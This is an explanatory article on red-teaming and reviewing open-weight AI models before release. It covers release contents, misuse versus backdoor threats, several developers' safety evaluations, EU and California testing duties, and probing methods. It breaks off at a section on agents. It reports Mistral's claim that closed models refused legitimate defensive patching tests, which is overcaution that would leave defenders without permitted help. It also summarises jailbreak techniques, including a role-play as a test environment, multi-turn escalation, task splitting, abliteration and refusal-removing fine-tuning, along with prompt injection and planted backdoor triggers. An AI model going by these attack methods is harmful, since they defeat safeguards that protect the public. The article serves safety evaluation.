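# Red-teaming and source-code review of open-weight AI models before public release

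## What is published with an open-weight model, and what can be reviewed beforehand?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) includes Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM in this group. Claude and most of OpenAI's GPT models are not open-weight, because their developers keep the weights private and offer the models only through an online service.

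Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Some developers therefore examine a model before release, and some also ask outsiders to do so. The reviewers may attack the model with prompts, retrain it, read the code that comes with it, or search its weights for planted behaviour. Much of this work is called red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm so that the developer learns of the failures before release.

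### Weights, checkpoints and fine-tuning

A language model is a very long calculation that takes in text and produces text. The weights are the numbers in that calculation, billions of them in most current models, and they determine how the model turns input into output. They come from training rather than being written by hand. During training, a program runs the model on enormous amounts of text, compares its predictions with what came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions.

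During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and usually publishes only the last one. A test result applies to the checkpoint the tester had. If the developer trains the model for another two weeks after the test, the published weights are not the ones that were tested. The result may well still hold, but someone has to check.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples or tasks. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers most questions and refuses some. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them again for other purposes. The *Transformers documentation* from Hugging Face, which runs a popular model-sharing site, gives a harmless example. Two chat models, Mistral and Zephyr, were fine-tuned from the same base model but use different conversation formats.

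### Open weights and open source

People often use "open-weight" and "open-source" interchangeably. In Lambert's short definition, an open-source model comes with its training data and training code as well as its weights. The Open Source Initiative, the organisation behind the standard definition of open-source software, gives a more exact test in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. The developer must release the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Everyone must also be free to use, study, modify and share the system without asking permission.

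That test lets a developer describe data it cannot share. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, Schneier finds this absurd. He argues that a neural network's training data is its source code because the data programs the model.

His point matters to reviewers however the dispute over the word is settled. In ordinary software, a reviewer can often trace a bad behaviour to the line of code that causes it, but this isn't possible with weights alone. The Open Source Initiative notes in its account of open weights that auditors cannot replicate a model's development without training code or intermediate checkpoints, which makes it hard to find out when and where a bias was introduced. Developers may also disclose very little. The model card (the document that describes a release) for Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, published in August 2026, describes the training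 data in a single sentence, as publicly available data, data from third parties and information from Meta's own products, curated by Meta staff and outside vendors.

A few projects, including EleutherAI's Pythia and the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2, publish nearly everything. Nvidia has released much, but not all, of the data for its Nemotron models.

A licence can also keep an open-weight model from being open source. According to Lambert, the licence for Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's July 2026 model, requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and pass a revenue threshold of $20 million. This conflicts with the Open Source Initiative's requirement that people be free to use a system without asking permission. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, nevertheless describes Kimi as both open-weight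 and open source.

### What a release contains

A release is a folder of files. The folder for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, a model of August 2025, is fairly typical, and most releases include some version of the following:

- Weight files hold the trained numbers. OpenAI divides those of gpt-oss-120b into 15 files of a little over 4 GB each, about 65 GB in all.
- A configuration file records the model's dimensions, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* likens it to a blueprint.
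- The tokenizer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with its own number) and turns the model's output back into text.
- The chat template arranges a conversation into one sequence of tokens, with markers that show who is speaking.
- Model code carries out the calculation. PBS, in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI*, calls the code that Meta released with its first LLaMA model in 2023 "the instructions that run the model".
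- A safety filter, which only some releases include, is a separate tool that checks prompts and replies and blocks harmful ones.

Of the published items, the model code varies most. The main folder of gpt-oss-120b contains no Python files, and people run the model with general-purpose software such as Hugging Face's Transformers library. A copy of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, by contrast, has 118 files totaling 1.56 TB, including several Python programs, one of which processes images. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (jifengwu2k, 2026) explains that when a user loads a model with "trust_remote_code=True", the Transformers library downloads Python code from the model's folder and runs it on the user's computer. Other software takes only the weights, configuration and tokenizer from the folder and supplies its own code for a fixed list of model designs. So a code reviewer must first find out which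 program users will run.

Changing a few lines of text published with a model can alter what the model does, even if its trained weights stay the same. Meta puts the chat template for Muse Glimmer inside the weight file, and an early version of that template could leave two conflicting instructions in the prompt about how hard the model should reason. This was an honest mistake with mild effects, and Meta corrected the template and told users to download the files again.

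A release may also contain several versions of one model. Meta offers Muse Glimmer in two compressed builds, which store each weight in roughly 4 bits so that the model fits on a home computer. Meta measured an average accuracy loss of 0.2% for one build and 1.0% for the other across 15 common benchmarks. Average accuracy does not show whether the model still refuses the requests it refused before compression, so a careful reviewer would test the compressed builds too.

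The small share of readable text in the gpt-oss-120b folder explains much of why review is limited. The folder contains 65 gigabytes of numbers and a little over 40 kilobytes of text that a person could read, including the licence but not the tokenizer's vocabulary or an index of the weights.

### Why publication raises the stakes

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have taken down its own page and published a better model, but it could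 not have reliably stopped people from using or sharing existing copies. Taking down the page can still slow the model's spread, as the UK AI Security Institute notes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*.

The developer also cannot see what people do with an open-weight model on their own hardware, because no usage data is sent back. By contrast, a company that runs a closed model on its own servers can monitor for misuse and ban accounts, as Anthropic did when it found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

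The developer also cannot rely on safety filters, because a filter sits outside the weights and a user who has the files can run the model without it. Casper and colleagues call such tools valuable to release and trivial to disable. Filters protect against accidents and save work for honest companies that build products on the model. Meta strongly recommends deploying Muse Glimmer with additional guardrails, and for common uses such as chatbots it evaluated the model together with filters on prompts and replies. Those results are a poor guide to how the model behaves without the filters.

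Open weights also benefit safety by letting far more people test the model. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study a system close to the frontier. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that they let people find and fix vulnerabilities. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and wrote that the opposite was at least as likely. Both sides can agree, though, that the public finds problems only after copies have spread. Before publication, the developer can still retrain the model, delay it, keep it closed, or open access in stages and monitor how people use it.

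### Two different threats

When people call an open-weight model dangerous, they may have either of two attackers in mind.

One risk is that a user turns an honestly developed model to harm. The easiest method is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. CBS News reports that Mindgard, a company that helps organisations defend their AI systems, jailbroke Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 by interfering with the standing instructions that govern its replies and getting it to respond as if it were in a secure test environment. The model then produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. The exercise took a week, and this account comes from Mindgard itself.

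Both open and closed models can be jailbroken, but open weights also let users tamper with the model itself. A user can fine-tune away a model's refusals, and the UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and some minutes of work can defeat even training methods designed to resist this. Another technique, "abliteration", edits a model so that it stops refusing requests of any kind. A search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models. Casper and colleagues write that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a defence can at most make this sufficiently difficult.

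In the other case, the user is honest but someone upstream has planted a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden in a model or its code until a particular input, the trigger, appears. For example, a coding assistant might write sound programs until a prompt mentions a certain bank, and then insert a security hole into the code. The backdoor could be planted by an employee of the developer, a supplier of training data, or a stranger who downloads a clean model, alters it and uploads it again under a similar name. Open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries. Casper and colleagues argue that this gives any single actor more chances to insert harmful behaviour and makes it harder to work out who is to blame.

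Misuse and backdoors require different evidence. A tester checking for misuse knows what to look for, such as help with a weapon, and can keep trying to elicit it until the model provides it or the budget runs out, but one checking for a backdoor knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. The developer's own testing is also weaker evidence about backdoors, since whoever planted one may work for the developer. A review before release cannot detect changes made later by someone who re-uploads an altered copy. To guard against that, users need evidence that their file is the one the developer published, which file signing can provide.

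A buyer can therefore infer little about one threat from a good result on the other, because a model that refuses every harmful request may still contain a backdoor, and one with no backdoor may be easy to adapt for harmful use.

### Four kinds of review

| Review | What reviewers do | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probing the shipped model | Send it prompts and study the replies | Can a user get harmful behaviour out of the model without changing it? |
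| Retraining it | Fine-tune a copy towards harmful tasks, then measure what it can do | How dangerous could an attacker make this model? |
| Reading its code | Read and test the human-written code that builds, loads or runs the model | Could the software harm the user's computer, or tamper with what goes into and comes out of the model? |
| Searching its weights | Examine the numbers, and the model's internal activity, for signs of a planted trigger | Is there evidence of hidden behaviour that ordinary prompts do not set off? |

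Probing is the easiest review to arrange, because a tester needs only a connection to a running model, but it also leaves the most questions unanswered when the weights will be made public. The UK AI Security Institute considers tests of inputs and outputs useful but unable to assess what happens once people modify the model. It regards testing the model's capabilities after adversarial retraining (often called malicious fine-tuning) as a crucial step before an open-weight release. Of the techniques it surveyed, the institute ranks two as most important. One is auditing with full access to the model, and the other is filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model can provide less of it when someone removes its refusals. These rankings are the best guesses of the institute's technical staff, and the institute says that future research could change them.

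## Which well-known models were tested before release, and what did the tests decide?

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 in three sizes, the largest with 70 billion weights. It had also trained a version with 34 billion but held it back because, according to the accompanying paper, there had not been enough time to red-team it. The state of testing therefore determined which versions the public could download. The link between testing and release is much harder to see for the best-known models of 2026.

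More than 350 people worked on the Llama 2 red team, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, misinformation, law and civil rights. They tried to get the model to help with crimes such as human trafficking, give unqualified medical or financial advice, and answer questions about nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Meta tracked progress by counting the prompts drawing a forbidden answer that one person could find in an hour. For the smallest model, this number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. It measures the model's refusals, which anyone with the weights can remove with further training.

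By the release of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Meta was also testing whether the model made people more dangerous. Pairs of volunteers had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some with only the internet and others with Llama as well. Meta found no significant difference between the two groups. In another study, 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts and half novices, attempted hacking challenges with and without the model, and Meta again found no significant gain. Such studies suit an open-weight release better than counting refusals, because they measure what a person can do with the model's help.

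Llama 4 followed in April 2025, and Meta later admitted to using specialised, unreleased versions of it to boost some benchmark scores, according to Fortune (2026). Those benchmarks tested capability rather than safety, but testing a different version from the one people can download is a problem for both kinds of test.

### Muse Spark as a closed model

Meta launched Muse Spark in its own app and website on 8 April 2026 but kept the weights private, unlike those of its open Llama models. The Decoder reported in *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, planned to release later versions openly. In May he called Muse Spark unsuitable for open release.

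Meta describes the tests that informed the launch in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, twenty days after the model's public release. Under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, Meta classifies a model as "high risk" if it could substantially contribute to one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios. Meta may then deploy the model only with safeguards that reduce the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

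Testers measured Muse Spark's knowledge of biology and chemistry, its skill at troubleshooting laboratory work, and its ability to help at the points where real attackers tend to get stuck. Meta could not rule out that the bare model would contribute to a chemical or biological attack, so it rated that risk high. It rated the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control (models that escape human oversight) as moderate or lower.

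To lower the chemical and biological rating, Meta relied on refusals, on detecting and deterring users who kept making malicious requests, and on monitoring possible attackers over longer periods. Publishing the weights would have ended the monitoring. The evidence about refusals also came from the deployed system. Muse Spark refused 98% of the dangerous requests in a biosecurity benchmark called BioTIER, compared with 75.4% for GPT-5.4. When an outside red team found a handful of working jailbreaks, Meta fixed most of them in its Meta AI product before launch.

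The rating of "moderate or lower" therefore applies to a service that Meta operates. The rating before safeguards is more relevant to a decision about publishing the weights.

Tests of the later closed versions did not make publication look any safer. In June, Meta (2026) judged the same safeguards adequate for Muse Spark Contemplating, in which several agents reason in parallel. In July, the company began offering an updated model through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model on Meta's servers. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives the results for Cybench, a set of 40 exercises drawn from security competitions, where the success rate on a single attempt rose from 65.4% to 92.9%. Meta could no longer rule out a high rating for cyber risk before safeguards, and it kept the high rating for chemistry and biology.

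The new version was also much harder to jailbreak. On StrongREJECT v2, a benchmark of forbidden requests, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time, compared with 25.2% for the April model. In the April report, that model's rate was 44.6% on a benchmark of the same name, against an attacker that adapted over several turns. Presumably Meta changed the attack or the scoring in between, so figures from different reports may not be comparable.

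Meta ran some of the July tests on a "helpful-only" copy of the model, which had not gone through refusal training, to find the upper limit of what the model could do. These tests are relevant to open weights because an attacker who removed the refusals from published weights would have a similar model. The attacker could then train it in harmful skills, which Meta's copy had not learned.

### Muse Glimmer and the inferred ratings

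In August 2026, Meta released Glimmer, its first open-weight Muse model. Meta made it by distillation, training it to imitate a larger model, Muse Spark. According to Meta, Glimmer falls outside the framework's definition of frontier AI because it is less capable than Muse Spark, but the company's preparedness team assessed it anyway as a precaution.

In the team's tests for chemical and biological risk, Glimmer did about as well as two open-weight models of similar size, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6, and worse than larger open-weight models. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats. This argument is based on marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible.

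The team inferred Glimmer's other two ratings, for cyber risk and loss of control, from those of Muse Spark 1.0. That model had received "moderate or lower" for both, and the team gave Glimmer the same ratings because it is broadly weaker. This is reasonable as far as capability goes. But Meta had also cited the model's refusals and the company's monitoring for misuse to justify Muse Spark's cyber rating, and Meta does not monitor downloaded copies. A broadly weaker model can still be good at one particular thing, and Meta built Glimmer for long tasks that involve writing code and operating software tools. Running the cyber tests on Glimmer would have settled whether it deserved the same cyber rating.

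The model card gives some results for attacks on the model's users, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. On one benchmark, prompt injection succeeded 28.4% of the time against Glimmer, 25.6% against Gemma and 40.3% against Qwen. The card mentions no attempt to fine-tune Glimmer for harm, the test that the UK AI Security Institute regards as crucial before an open-weight release. Meta concedes that its testing "has not, and could not, cover all scenarios", and it tells developers to run their own safety tests.

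### Why Meta opened Muse Spark after all

On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a full-sized model. It has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active for any one token, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It can run on two linked Mac Studio computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*, so a user does not need a data centre.

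The model derives from Muse Spark 1.2, with additional safety training to suit it for use outside Meta's controls, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), which cites the technology site SiliconANGLE. The training was meant to make the model harder to misuse when people run it without guardrails, according to a post on the blog of PyTorch, a widely used AI software library, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model*. Both accounts describe the training, but only test results can show how well it worked. For open weights, the most important result is how much of the training survives attempts to undo it, and the UK AI Security Institute's findings on tamper-resistant training are a reason not to assume that much of it survives.

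The tests seem unlikely to explain Meta's change of course. In Meta's own evaluations, the Muse Spark line looked more dangerous before safeguards in July than in April, because cyber risk had joined chemical and biological risk. Version 1.2 came later still. User monitoring had helped lower those ratings, and Meta gave it up for every downloaded copy.

Muse Spark was no longer Meta's best model, because days earlier the company had announced Muse Wonder, a stronger, closed model. Wang said in TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. If so, a model becomes eligible for release partly because Meta has a stronger one.

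Competition with China probably mattered as well. Lambert (2026) estimates in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, the American company Reflection's first model, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. An Indian Express editorial, *Meta's open-weight gambit points to AI's changing global play*, also presents the release as an attempt to regain lost ground.

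There is also a safety argument for the release, again based on marginal risk, and Meta's own figures give it some support. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July, and Meta included it in the Glimmer model card for comparison. The table compares the percentage scores in that card with those in Meta's April and July reports. All six tests cover scientific knowledge or laboratory troubleshooting.

| Test | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Glimmer | Kimi K3 |
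|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (virology) | 49.7 | 52.0 | 37.0 | 48.0 |
| MBCT | 54.4 | 53.2 | 41.5 | 58.9 |
| HPCT | 55.7 | 61.9 | 52.3 | 59.6 |
| WMDP, biology | 88.4 | 89.0 | 86.5 | 89.1 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 85.6 | 87.0 | 75.2 | 84.2 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 87.3 | 88.0 | 80.2 | 81.9 |

Kimi K3 beat the April version of Muse Spark on three tests and lost to it on the other three. Gaps of a point or two mean little, since the scores Meta recorded for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first three tests changed by 1.4 to 2.3 points from one report to the next. If would-be attackers could already download Kimi K3, publishing Muse Spark in October added less to their options than publishing it in April would have.

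That argument has two weaknesses. First, Meta's high rating also drew on tests of the steps where attackers get stuck, and the April results on those tests were mixed. The best of three unnamed open models in Meta's comparison equalled Muse Spark at carrying out operations, scored slightly higher on biological threats (56.3% to 50.0%) and fell well short on chemical ones (53.3% to 66.7%). Second, marginal risk can accumulate across releases. Each developer compares its model with the last one published and finds that it adds little risk, and that model then becomes the comparison for the next. The total danger can therefore grow a good deal without any single release looking reckless.

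### Mistral Large 4 and staged release

The French company Mistral released its largest model in stages. In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through an API, where it can filter replies, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if a serious problem emerges. It publishes the weights later, and after that it can no longer withdraw the model.

On 6 October 2026 Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion weights, 49 billion of them active. Mistral said that, until it released the weights, cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities would red-team the model in real-world settings, using a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". This was sensible, because testers who have to work around the service's filters learn mostly about the filters rather than the model.

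Mistral promised the red-teaming and, in the same paragraph, unconditionally promised to release the weights by the end of the month. It had therefore told its customers about the release before the tests were finished, though it may well have been ready to delay if the testers had found something alarming. The whole exercise had to fit into 23 days.

Mistral reported that the preview solved 93% of the Cybench hacking exercises. Muse Spark 1.1 had scored almost exactly the same in July, when Meta found that it could not rule out a high rating for cyber risk. Meta responded by adding refusals and user monitoring, while Mistral advertised its model's score as a reason to want the weights. The companies may have run the exercises differently, and Meta also based its rating on other tests, some of which its model mostly failed.

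Mistral argues that defenders need this ability and that closed models don't provide it. Repairing software often starts with reproducing an attack to prove that the flaw is real. On a test that requires reproducing an attack and then patching the flaw, Mistral Large 4 scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused. Mistral adds that attackers increasingly jailbreak the closed models anyway, so the refusals mainly hinder defenders. But attackers also need to reproduce the flaw, and they can skip the patch. Only a company that runs the model itself can try to tell attackers from defenders by their behaviour.

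Mistral published the weights on 29 October, after giving the preview model three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%. Anyone who red-teamed the preview in the first week of October therefore examined a noticeably weaker model than the one the public received. However, Mistral kept working with security companies after the preview and may have given them newer checkpoints.

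The release post's safety result is a refusal rate. Mistral took the cyber-related prompts from three public benchmarks and found that the final model refused 96.6% of the malicious ones, up from about 95% for the preview and the highest rate it measured among open models. This average is useful to a company that plans to offer the model to its staff or customers, but it covers only the model as shipped, before any retraining. The post also quotes the consultancy Booz Allen, which found that the model matched other leading models at detecting vulnerabilities in source code. That finding measures the model's usefulness, and a government agency worried about the release would want a different test.

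### Other open-weight releases of 2026

Most public data on model safety comes from the developers' own testing, as iAfrica's article on the safety company Gray Swan, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, points out. Rivals or outside testers have also published figures for several prominent open-weight models.

| Model | Result | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Refused 94% of harmful cyber requests | Mistral |
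| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | Refused 87% of the same requests | Mistral |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Refused 51% of the same requests | Mistral |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | Refused 84% of the same requests; prompt injection succeeded 25.6% of the time on one benchmark | Mistral; Meta |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | Prompt injection succeeded 94.3% of the time on a different benchmark | Gray Swan, reported by iAfrica |
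| Beam 1.0 (Reflection) | Scored 34% on an index of finding and patching security flaws, where Mistral Large 4 scored 51% | Mistral |

These figures do not show what the developers did before release. DeepSeek may have known how its model responds to requests for hacking help and judged the result acceptable. Mistral chose the prompts and sells a competing product, so its lead of under three points over Kimi K3 is weaker evidence than the 40-odd-point gap between Kimi K3 and DeepSeek. The two prompt-injection figures come from different tests and are not comparable. Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, said the reason to publish such numbers is that a company hosting an open-weight model itself wants to know that the model behaves reasonably by default.

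In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines, the American company behind the open-weight model Inkling, rejects releasing weights indiscriminately and makes safety testing a necessary part of its release process. It thinks a developer should ask before release which harmful tasks a model can complete, how accessible the model is, and what happens if someone removes the guardrails. The refusal rates in the table don't show what happens once the guardrails are gone. OpenAI tried to find this out for gpt-oss in 2025 by training the model to be harmful before releasing it.

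### Legal duties to test

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing (the Act's term for red-teaming). The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

A common rule of thumb is to estimate the number of operations by multiplying the active weights by the tokens of training text, then by six. With 42 billion active weights, Muse Spark Open would cross the threshold at about 40 trillion tokens, and Mistral Large 4, with 49 billion, at about 34 trillion. Reinforcement learning adds more operations. The largest version of Llama 3.1 was well over the threshold in 2024, with 405 billion weights, all of them active, and more than 15 trillion tokens. The duty can therefore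 clearly apply to open-weight models, although the threshold is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is.

The Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't affect whether a developer must red-team a model. According to TechCentral.ie, Article 53 frees truly open-source models from some documentation requirements, provided they pose no systemic risk. Models that do pose a systemic risk must meet every requirement, whatever their licence. Below that threshold, Article 55 doesn't require any developer to test a model, open or closed.

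The EU AI Act's testing requirements are fairly loose. Article 55 does not require developers to try retraining the model or to use outside testers. A voluntary code of practice adds some detail. Mistral signed it, but Meta refused and must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover and, according to TechCentral.ie, can also require assessments before a release.

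California's SB 53 has applied to developers of both open and closed models since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. A model with as few active weights as Muse Spark Open is unlikely to reach the Californian threshold. If the developer of a covered model has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish a safety framework. The developer chooses its own tests, but when it releases the model it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part.

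## How does a red team probe the model as it will be shipped?

Under the EU's AI Act, some developers must carry out adversarial testing but can choose the method. Most red teams follow similar steps. They choose which harms to test, define what counts as a violation, recruit people who know the subject, attack the model and grade its answers. Then the developer repairs the model and the team attacks it again.

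The team first has to set up the right model, which for an open-weight release means the final checkpoint, in each compressed form that people will run, with the published chat template and without any filter that a user could leave out. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is a careful example. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of the US standards agency NIST that evaluates AI models. It downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), and ran them on its own servers. It used the 8-bit version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results to check its set-up.

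A model's settings can matter as much as its files. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Lightning can reason before it answers or reply immediately. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) reports that its risk score on a benchmark of dangerous requests was 25.8 with reasoning and 56.4 without. A team that tested only the reasoning mode would have missed the higher risk.

### Choosing the harms and defining a violation

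Red teams usually start from a taxonomy, a categorized list of the harms they will test for. Microsoft and Nvidia published one in October 2026 for companies that use open-weight models. It covers 30 types of risk in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction, and bias (Help Net Security, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026).

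A taxonomy for one subject can be much more detailed. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the hacking taxonomy that Scale AI uses, which covers eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate.

The team also needs a written rule for what counts as a violation, because reviewers may otherwise reach different verdicts on the same conversation. The rule has to consider more than the topic. In an example from Oathout and colleagues, a model that explains the idea of ransomware has done far less harm than one that writes a program able to lock up a hospital's files.

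Scale's graders give each conversation two scores. They first judge what the user asked for, before reading the reply, because a dangerous reply makes an innocent prompt look malicious. They then judge how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. Someone who receives an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while someone who receives working code only has to find a target. Under this system, a working scanner is a medium-level finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target.

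The graders score the whole conversation, because attackers often split a job into harmless-looking pieces. The graders also disregard cover stories, such as a claim to be a professional security tester.

### Expert attackers and prepared prompts

Specialists can tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous, and can keep probing when a reply comes close to what an attacker would need. For cyber misuse, Scale uses people with offensive-security skills. This kind of testing is slow. Mindgard's jailbreak of Kimi 2.6 took a week and covered one model.

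Specialists can also write prompts for a program to send to many models. Scale's hacking set contains 1,849 human-written prompts, each sent as a single message. In September 2026, Scale ran it against six unnamed models. A language model judged the replies and counted a violation when a reply was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The highest violation rate was 44%, for what Oathout and colleagues call the leading open-weight model. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two below 1%.

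This is good evidence that people refused by the closed models can get help elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about open-weight models in general, because Mistral, using different prompts, measured refusal rates from 51% to 97% across five such models. Scale also sells red-teaming to AI developers, companies and governments, so it benefits when the problem looks serious.

CAISI does not sell testing services, but it works in a political setting. It evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to study Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary announced the findings as proof that American AI dominates. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 public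 and private benchmarks.

In the jailbreak test, the testers sent overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports 95–100% against 5–12%, a gap about as wide. One of the American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so the result doesn't show that publishing weights makes a model easy to jailbreak. DeepSeek's training is a more likely explanation.

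Larger prompt sets cover more harms. MLCommons (2025), an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, graded models on their replies to 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories. It did not give developers the prompts or access to the judging model in advance, which made it harder for them to train for the test.

Automated scanners make these tests easy to repeat. Nvidia's garak is a free program that sends a model a large library of known attacks and checks the replies with automatic detectors. Nvidia advises companies to start with a garak scan, compare the results with their own thresholds, and retrain the model where it falls short. A developer can easily scan every new checkpoint, which can catch the return of an old fault, but can also train the model against these well-known attacks. Nvidia's marketing piece *Can You Audit an AI Model for Security Vulnerabilities?* (2026) presents the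 scanner as only part of an audit, which also covers the training data (where available), the guardrails and the controls around the running system.

### Attacks over several turns

A program can also write its own attacks, adapting each message to the model's last reply. It might start with innocent questions and gradually make them more harmful, split a forbidden task into parts, adopt a role, exploit an ambiguity, or rephrase a refused request. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a study for the networking company Cisco, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested these five strategies on eight open-weight models.

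They first sent each model 1,024 separate prompts, drawn at random from a private Cisco database. For the second test, they wrote 96 harmful goals and had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, pursue them with the five strategies. The conversations averaged five to ten turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether each conversation had achieved its goal.

| Model | Success with single prompts | Success over several turns |
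|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu) | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 15.3% | 25.9% |

The average success rate rose from 13% to 64%. Cisco describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, though its figures give a range of 1.7 to 8.5 times. OpenAI had reported that gpt-oss-20b refused 96% to 98% of requests in its own jailbreak tests. Cisco's results with single prompts were broadly similar, but its attacks through conversations succeeded about 40% of the time.

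Every model did worse over several turns, so the direction of the result is convincing. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the two tests used different sets of harmful goals, and an attacker who can respond to a refusal gets several attempts instead of one. Cisco also defined failure broadly, including inappropriate content and the disclosure of a model's private instructions, so a successful attack in this table may be much less serious than a violation under Scale's rule.

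GPT-3.5 Turbo is a weak choice for both attacker and judge. A better attacker might have succeeded more often, and a better judge might have rejected some of the successes. Cisco warns of false positives and false negatives, and its paper doesn't describe any human check of the grades.

Cisco attributes the differences between models largely to how much each developer cared about safety. That may be part of the reason, but size may matter too, since Gemma 3 1B has about a billion weights and Llama 3.3 has 70 billion. A very small model may fail to produce a harmful answer because it can't keep track of the conversation. Gemma's result with single prompts was worse than those of Phi-4, GLM and gpt-oss, which doesn't suggest unusually strong safety training. Cisco proposes testing different sizes of the same model, which would help to show how much size matters.

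Cisco also had a product to promote. It ran the tests with AI Validation, part of a security package it sells, and says in its paper that the findings are meant partly to show the value of such products.

### Models that act as agents

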